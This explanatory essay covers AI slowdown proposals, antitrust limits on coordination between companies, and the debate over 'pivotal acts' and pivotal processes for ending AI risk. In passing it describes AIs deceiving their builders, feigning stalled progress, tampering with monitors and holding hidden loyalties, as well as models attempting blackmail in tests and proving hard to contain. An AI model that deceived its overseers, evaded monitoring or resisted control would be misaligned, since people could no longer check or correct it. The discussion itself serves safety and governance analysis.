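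In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also criticises the plan because he thinks nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project add that scientists don't know how to determine what a model might do in future, so case-by-case review could give dangerous work official approval. This is the most serious objection to any standard that depends on tests. Test results would be most misleading for a model that could recognise when it was being tested.

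Anthropic has begun to follow its own plan with a 14-day training delay, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Alignment and security research are exempt, and the blog Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if Anthropic lets them see enough. Tech Trenches also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling its shares, lists the delay, which Amodei presented as a safety measure, as a business risk.

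On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in one respect, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. They think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such a limit would restrain leading developers as well as careless ones, but nobody has proposed a way to measure it.

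Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

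### Who would benefit from the rules

Not everyone believes the companies are sincere. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits, but the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use cannot.

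The objection is strong when a rule applies to every developer. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Legislators can avoid most of this disparity by exempting small developers, and they have done so. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would reserve its strictest checks for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

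An exemption leaves a different gap. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with a tenth of the compute in about two years, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. Safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. To cover such models, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would regulate more of the companies Sacks wants to protect.

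The shortage of qualified evaluators could itself cause harm. In the opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx imagines three approved inspectors with nine-month waiting lists, which would work much like a ban for anyone who could not wait. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors examine the market for evaluators every year. Sacks also doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he claims that it has close ties to the company's investors and staff. A public body, or an evaluator that a regulator picks and pays, would address that complaint better than one the company chose.

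Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI suspects another kind of capture. He likes Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe were imminent. He proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. That is a fair test, and much better than guessing at motives. Companies can want a rule both to protect people and to protect their lead, and the public should care mainly about the rule's contents.

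Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. It would owe about $41 billion a year even if it paused. A company in that position might sincerely want a slowdown but still lobby against a long one.

As of early December, no such law had passed. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and better security against model theft.

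American officials have sometimes acted without waiting for a new law. According to Fortune (2026), they used export controls to have Fable taken down, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But the United States has no published rule that would let companies know in advance when the government will step in.

### Agreements between competitors

In September, Sacks asked the leading companies why they don't simply agree to slow down, and said they should stop pretending that antitrust law has to be suspended first. He is right that any company may slow down by itself. His further suggestion that the companies agree not to build superintelligence is less sound, because antitrust law does restrict agreements between companies.

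American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its motive, and executives who make one can go to prison. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous in a particular industry.

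Safety standards have a better chance under antitrust law, because judges usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition, but the process has to be fair. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the plastic maker sue. If AI companies meet regularly to write common standards, as the White House Accord asks them to, a start-up or open-weight developer excluded by their rules could make the same accusation.

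Conditional promises also carry some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against a publisher of advertising inserts after its chief executive explained on a public investor call the terms on which the company would end a price war. The commission regarded this as an invitation to collude. A promise to adopt stronger safeguards if others do is far easier to defend than an offer to raise prices, but a promise to postpone a profitable product if others do looks more like such an offer.

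European law is somewhat more flexible, since it allows restrictive agreements that bring enough benefit to consumers. But it still punishes companies that agree to hold back technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Companies can share test results and publish their own frameworks with little antitrust risk. They can also lobby together for a law, because American courts protect joint lobbying. Agreeing to limit training or to set a common release date is riskier, and Amodei acknowledges that the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Congress could grant an exemption, but a law that imposed the limit directly would do more, because it would also bind companies that refused to join.

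### Beyond the reach of a standard

Even if all of this worked in the United States and Europe, a developer elsewhere might not comply. In the last section's example, all ten developers were likely to use an alignment method only if each was almost certain to use it. A binding standard could make each of them almost certain to. But if nine were almost certain to comply and the tenth, in another country, had an even chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be only about 50%, however strict the rule was for the other nine.

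Followers also limit how long the leaders can slow down without losing their lead. If a follower is L months behind and keeps its normal pace, while the leaders slow to a fraction s of theirs, the follower catches up after L/(1 − s) months. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. At that distance, the leaders would lose their advantage after six months if they halved their pace, or after fifteen if they slowed by a fifth. The actual times should be longer, because followers learn a great deal from the leaders' models and would probably slow down with them. Controls on chip exports would extend them further, which is one reason Amodei wants both the controls and a slower pace.

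A regulator can fine a foreign company that sells in its market, and the EU can exclude the company's model. But regulators can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or stop a foreign laboratory from training one for use in its own country. A foreign government may also refuse to adopt the same rule if it suspects the leaders of trying to preserve their lead.

Secret projects are even harder to regulate. Rules that apply when a company releases a model give it a reason to keep its strongest models for internal use, where they can do AI research without outside scrutiny. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both address internal use, and embedded evaluators would help, so legislators can close much of this gap for private companies. Governments have left the gap open for their own projects. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security work, and no state law could open a classified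 federal laboratory to inspection.

A standard could therefore end the acute risk period by itself only if very few developers could build a dangerous AI, the same regulators had authority over all of them, and the tests could detect danger in new kinds of system. Otherwise it would only delay the danger. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, and a standard could gain part of that time without anyone building an AGI first. It would also provide some groundwork for a later treaty.

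A standard is also the easiest of the coercive proposals to undo. A parliament can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but it can just as easily relax one that has become expensive, and the companies asking for the change may be much richer by then.

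## Acting alone or through many institutions

Under a treaty or a standard, many companies and governments share the work of ending the acute risk period, whereas a group that melted the world's chips would do it alone. Andrew Critch argued in two 2022 posts that this difference is crucial. He wants humanity to change course substantially but doesn't want any one company, government or AI to make that change for everyone else.

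### Harm before anyone acts

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, from April 2022, Critch imagines a company that spends years planning to shut down its rivals by force once it has AGI. He expects the plan to do damage before the company attacks anyone, even if it never builds the AI it needs.

The company's problems begin with hiring, because it needs people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which then start to avoid the company. The staff also stop trusting one another, because an attitude of "us against the world" is hard to keep up as the company grows, and employees who question the plan look like possible traitors. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Hurrying at that point is risky, because an AI that directed the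 attack might be deceiving the people who built it.

Rivals would probably hear of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They would fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects frightened companies to take more risks to build AGI first.

Suppose the plan has a 5% chance of leading to a successful act, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%. On average, that lowers the risk by two percentage points. If the fear the plan causes raises the risk by three points in the other 95% of cases, the plan does more harm than good. Critch gives no figures himself and names no real company as an example.

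He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet. He suggests non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. But he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build such tools.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded obviously impossible in real life. Another reader pointed out that people who favour pivotal acts mostly expect institutions like the United Nations to do nothing, so telling them the job belongs to the UN doesn't help. The researcher John Wentworth complained that Critch lists the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Wentworth believes that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after rivals react. If he means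 a factor of at least a hundred, joint action has at most a 1% chance of success. He gives no argument for such a confident forecast, but he is right that Critch needed to make the comparison.

### The AI immune system

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), separates a result from the way people bring it about. His example of a result is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, becomes much more secure, and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

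A single company building all this would have to replace software on billions of devices and put emitters within reach of data centres in nearly every country, mostly without permission. Critch would call that a pivotal act, although its purpose is defensive.

In a pivotal process, many institutions would each do a part. One firm might design the emitters while software companies secured their own products. Each government would decide whether to install emitters, where to put them and who could fire them. A cautious country could wait to see how the emitters worked in a neighboring country. Critch thinks this is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and more feasible because nobody has to prepare in secret to change the whole world. He says the coordination would be very difficult and may fail, and he leaves open whether the immune system would be enough.

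Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but draws a different lesson. If every act strong enough to work is dangerous, he says, nobody should advocate that one group carry it out alone.

Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler.

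A commenter called anonymousaisafety argued that a non-nuclear EMP device probably needs an explosive warhead, so a network of them may really be a network of missiles. If a network in the United States detects a rogue AI in China, it must either fire into China or let the AI run.

The same commenter sketched a monitoring system that would be hard to hack. A group of computers inspects internet traffic but can send only short encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a supervising machine, and a person reviews each alert. But an attacker who took over one of the computers might send a convincing false alert and so choose what the emitters destroyed. Another reader added that a detector needs updates to recognise new AIs, and each update gives a rogue AI another chance to tamper with it.

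Honest mistakes could be as bad. If the system watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, the reviewers would have to catch a thousand false alarms a year.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that the immune system needs a great deal of force, even if many countries share the work. But dividing the work still matters, because few people would feel safer if one company controlled all the armies that separate governments control now.

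### Whether people should discuss pivotal acts

Rob Bensinger of MIRI says people should obviously choose a process if it turns out to be the most promising option, but he objects to ruling out acts at the start. He argues that every extra institution makes a plan slower and harder to check for mistakes, and he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without them.

He also separates two meanings of "safer". A choice can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests they had not approved. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but Bensinger thinks the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a developer that refused to stop a careless rival would not cause a disaster itself, but its staff might still die in one caused by the rival.

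Bensinger adds that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should not make the idea shameful to talk about, because the team that faces the decision would then have to improvise. Suppose that discouraging the idea calms rivals and lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in the 90% of cases where nobody needs an act. Discouraging it is then worthwhile unless doing so raises the risk by more than nine points in the other 10%.

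Most of this conflict disappears if the people who study pivotal acts are not the people building AGI. The harms Critch describes come from a company that intends to attack its competitors. Those competitors would have much less to fear from a university that openly examined when such an attack could be justified, and the university's work would give Bensinger most of the preparation he wants.

### Many small changes

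Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook useful options. His example is a process that each year might persuade a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. Yudkowsky's definition excludes it because no single step is decisive.

Suppose that each year there is an 80% chance that a fifth of the remaining careless developers reform. On average, 42% of the original group would still be careless after five years, and 17% after ten. If the group started with ten developers, nearly two would be left after ten years. This would be a large improvement, but it would not end the acute risk period. Governments would still have to restrain the last two, which should be much easier than restraining ten.

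Kulveit explains the disagreement in *Continuity Assumptions*. People who expect AI abilities to jump tend to divide AIs into weak ones that can't help with alignment and strong ones that kill everybody, and actions into weak and pivotal ones. People who expect steady growth look instead for "steering forces" that push development in a safer direction.

If AI improves steadily, an AI that deceives people clumsily should appear before one that deceives them well. Developers could then test for deception throughout training and stop training if the scores rose. A commenter objected that an AI could grow steadily from a small child's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, leaving nobody time to learn from the stages in between. Kulveit answered that the developer would still have to choose to continue past human level, and that sensible monitoring would catch the rapid improvement. Another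 reader doubted this, because a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

Events since 2022 have partly supported Kulveit. Developers have caught models attempting blackmail in fictional tests long before any model could take over the world. But capabilities can jump sharply from one stage to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

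### Facts and values

In the comments on Critch's second post, Kulveit, who favored pivotal processes, guessed that planned pivotal acts have a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger, who favored pivotal acts, gave about the same odds that pivotal processes would be what saves humanity, if anything does.

The two sides disagree mostly about facts, namely how suddenly AI abilities will arrive and how much governments can do in time. Wentworth and Critch also disagree about whether a small group could carry out an act after its rivals had begun to react. Critch's objections are mainly about the chance of survival, so he would have to reconsider them if he became convinced that no process could work.

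Values matter more when the choice is between extinction and tyranny. Suppose acting alone gives humanity a 40% chance of survival, half of it under a permanent dictatorship, while a joint process gives a 25% chance of survival with no risk of dictatorship. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction should prefer the joint process, since it offers a 25% chance of surviving in freedom rather than 20%. Someone who considers dictatorship half as good as surviving in freedom should prefer acting alone, since the 20% chance of dictatorship then counts as 10%, which brings the total to 30%.

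Wentworth imagined a harmless virus that would make everyone immune to all other viruses. He said that people should obviously release it, because official approval and distribution would take at least a decade. Many people would refuse to infect anyone without asking, however many lives it saved, and a better forecast would not settle that disagreement because it is about values.

### Trading technical ability for political ability

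A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested placing acts and processes on one scale. At one end, someone who could build a planet-sized aligned AI in a basement would not need anyone's cooperation, while at the other, a leader with unlimited political power would not need advanced technology. Realistic plans need some technology and some political power, and a group with less of one needs more of the other.

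The idea is useful because it uses politics to make the technical problem easier. Melting the world's chips without permission takes nanotechnology that only a superhuman AI could design, but with permission, inspectors could switch most of them off by hand. The same commenter says developers should use the weakest AI that can do a job, much as a phone app should request only the permissions it needs.

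Critch liked the comment and added that technical ability mainly helps a group to do good on its own, while political ability helps it to respect other people's boundaries and consent. This gives political ability too much credit, since the commenter's example of unlimited political ability is a national leader who takes over the world.

### A plan that stakeholders vote on

The most detailed design for a pivotal process comes from the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wants an AI system that would end the acute risk period ethically, without creating dangers worse than the present ones. It would work roughly like this:

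1. AIs help scientists write a mathematical model of the world that people can read and check.
2. Representatives of different groups, the stakeholders, state in the same mathematical language what they want and what must not happen.
3. An AI searches for plans inside the model, and a computer tries to prove that each plan stays within those limits.
4. A program calculates how much each plan benefits each stakeholder and selects a compromise.
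5. The stakeholders compare the plan with what would happen without it, and vote on whether to go ahead.
6. The system carries out the plan for a limited time, giving small tasks to narrower AIs.

The plan could still be drastic. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie mention nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as options the stakeholders might choose. Unlike with a pivotal act, many people would have examined and approved the plan.

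The result of a compromise depends on the rule used and on who is included. Suppose three stakeholders score each plan by how much better off it would make them. Plan A gives them 6, 6 and 1, while Plan B gives each of them 4. Two of the three prefer A, but the mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the gains, selects B by 64 to 36. The rule protects a minority only if it is included in the bargaining; without the third stakeholder, it would select A by 36 to 16.

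Kolly and Segerie also note that the stakeholders might be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and that nobody has said how much weight each should get. They warn that major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on. The process therefore could not begin without an agreed halt, which is a large part of what a pivotal process is meant to achieve.

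The proofs are also limited because they cover a model of the world, not the world itself. Davidad suggests that the founding coalition might let the top-level plan run for some decades. Kolly and Segerie describe a limit of perhaps a week and think relying on an incomplete list of harms for decades could be risky.

In 2024 davidad wrote that his programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, had largely superseded the draft. A reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* put the programme's funding at $74 million over four years. The money was for research and did not cover a coalition of stakeholders.

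### Acting first and handing power back

If no such coalition exists in time, a small group may have to act alone. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but that without one, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He also thinks it morally imperative that a small group not decide how the future goes.

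His solution is for the group to end the acute risk period and make no other lasting decisions. It would then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals for all time, and that the same would be true of any modern society.

Soares is optimistic partly because he thinks that anyone who solves alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to give up power. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of want to avoid imposing their own values. This is weak evidence, because people without power often intend to share it, and the researchers who align an AI may not be the executives or officials who control it.

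It would also be hard to end the acute risk period without shaping what came after. Somebody would have to decide which countries could keep their chips and how long the ban would last. Those decisions would help determine who was rich and well armed when the handover came.

Haydn Belfield, commenting on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, preferred an agreement between governments before anyone deploys such an AI. Bensinger objected that the time between the first human-level AI scientists and AIs that people can't match may be only one to five years, which he thought too short to build new international institutions by slow consensus. Belfield answered that states can negotiate arms control in under five years. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed it in 1972. But the treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge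 scale, which makes the example less encouraging.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group that acts alone may be mistaken. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who takes it tends to be the one who most overestimates its value. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten developers could each carry out a pivotal act that would be harmful. Each assesses the act carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

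One commenter on Critch's first post suggested a norm that good people who can carry out a pivotal act should do it. The commenter argued that bad people would ignore any norm and that good people would not need to race one another, and saw no reason why teams would systematically misjudge the risk that their own AI was misaligned. The curse is one such reason, because even if the average team judges the risk correctly, the team that acts will usually be overconfident.

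The remedy is to require agreement, but too strict a rule would also block an act that humanity needed. The table also includes a necessary act that each developer has a 60% chance of correctly supporting.

| Agreement required | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a necessary act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of ten | 7% | 99% |
| At least six of ten | 0.01% | 63% |
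| All ten | Almost zero | 0.6% |

With these numbers, asking for two more opinions removes most of the danger with little downside, while giving everyone a veto would almost guarantee inaction. MIRI's draft treaty would have a milder form of that problem because either the United States or China can block a decision.

Having several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Ten teams that relied on one AI's report could share its errors, so they would need separate evidence as well as separate votes.

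### Who could authorise an act

Even ten wise developers would have no right to decide for everyone else. One reader criticised Critch for using the word "legitimate" to describe regulation, because it can blur different complaints, such as that a plan won't work or that an agency hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and wrote instead about a broader base of "consensual actors". His new wording is clearer, but it doesn't specify whose consent is necessary.

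Eight billion people can't each consent to a pivotal act, and requiring it would give every person a veto. Governments can consent for their citizens, and elected governments have more right to do so. A national parliament can authorise a shutdown in its own country. The UN Security Council has the best legal claim to authorise force across borders, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. A coalition of many states would have a weaker legal claim than the Council, but a much stronger one than a company's board.

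In an emergency, people sometimes accept action without consent. A firefighter may break down a door if the danger is near, there is no gentler way in, and the damage is reasonable. But firefighters leave afterwards, and the owner can complain to somebody with authority over them. A group able to disable every rival AI project would have to give up that power voluntarily, because nobody else could force it to.

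Critch's emergency tools would fit better in a public body that worked under rules set in advance. A law could specify what evidence justifies a shutdown, which officials must approve it, when it ends and who pays for mistakes. The body would not have to announce each operation. Police don't warn a suspect before a search, but a judge approves the search and a court can review it later. This would work only if the courts and the legislature kept enough power to punish the body that holds the tools.

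### The danger of a coup

The research organisation Forethought has studied how people could use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AIs could do their work, a few people might be able to seize power without anyone else's help.

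"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. An organisation's AIs might be loyal only to its leaders. Someone might give the AIs a hidden loyalty. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

A secret pivotal-act project would have nearly all of these features by design. Its AI would obey a small team and be much stronger than anyone else's, and outsiders could not inspect it. The team might sincerely intend to give up power, but a member, a thief or the team's own government could take over the system and use it for other purposes.

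Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to powerful systems and oversight of how people use them. These safeguards would also obstruct a pivotal act. An AI trained to refuse when a few people ask it to override every government could not easily tell a rescuer from a dictator, since both would ask for much the same thing. Developers therefore have to choose which risk worries them more. A process with many overseers avoids much of this conflict, because the AI can require their approval before helping.

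### Critch's prediction in late 2026

In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. None of them has announced a plan for one since, but commercial rewards and rivalry with China were enough to make them race anyway. Critch's prediction that an intention to attack rivals would make racing worse could still be right, but avoiding that intention is not enough to prevent a race.

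Some of the distrust he described has appeared too. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include safety researchers as well as people who want faster progress, and the organisers had counted more than a thousand by 24 November. Anthropic has not threatened anyone's hardware, so it seems a company can lose the trust of people who share its fears merely by trying to be first.

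On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

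Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Doing so would also give a few people the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Rivals who can't see what the model does, or what its owners mean to do with it, have reason to fear it even if nobody is planning a pivotal act. The evaluators who began working inside both companies in the autumn could reduce some of that fear if the companies let them examine the unreleased models and report what they find.

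Critch can also point to some progress. The heads of competing companies have called for slower AI development, and more than a thousand employees have asked the American government for the means to enforce a slowdown. But four years after he proposed a pivotal process, no group of institutions can stop a careless developer in another country, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Bensinger expected.
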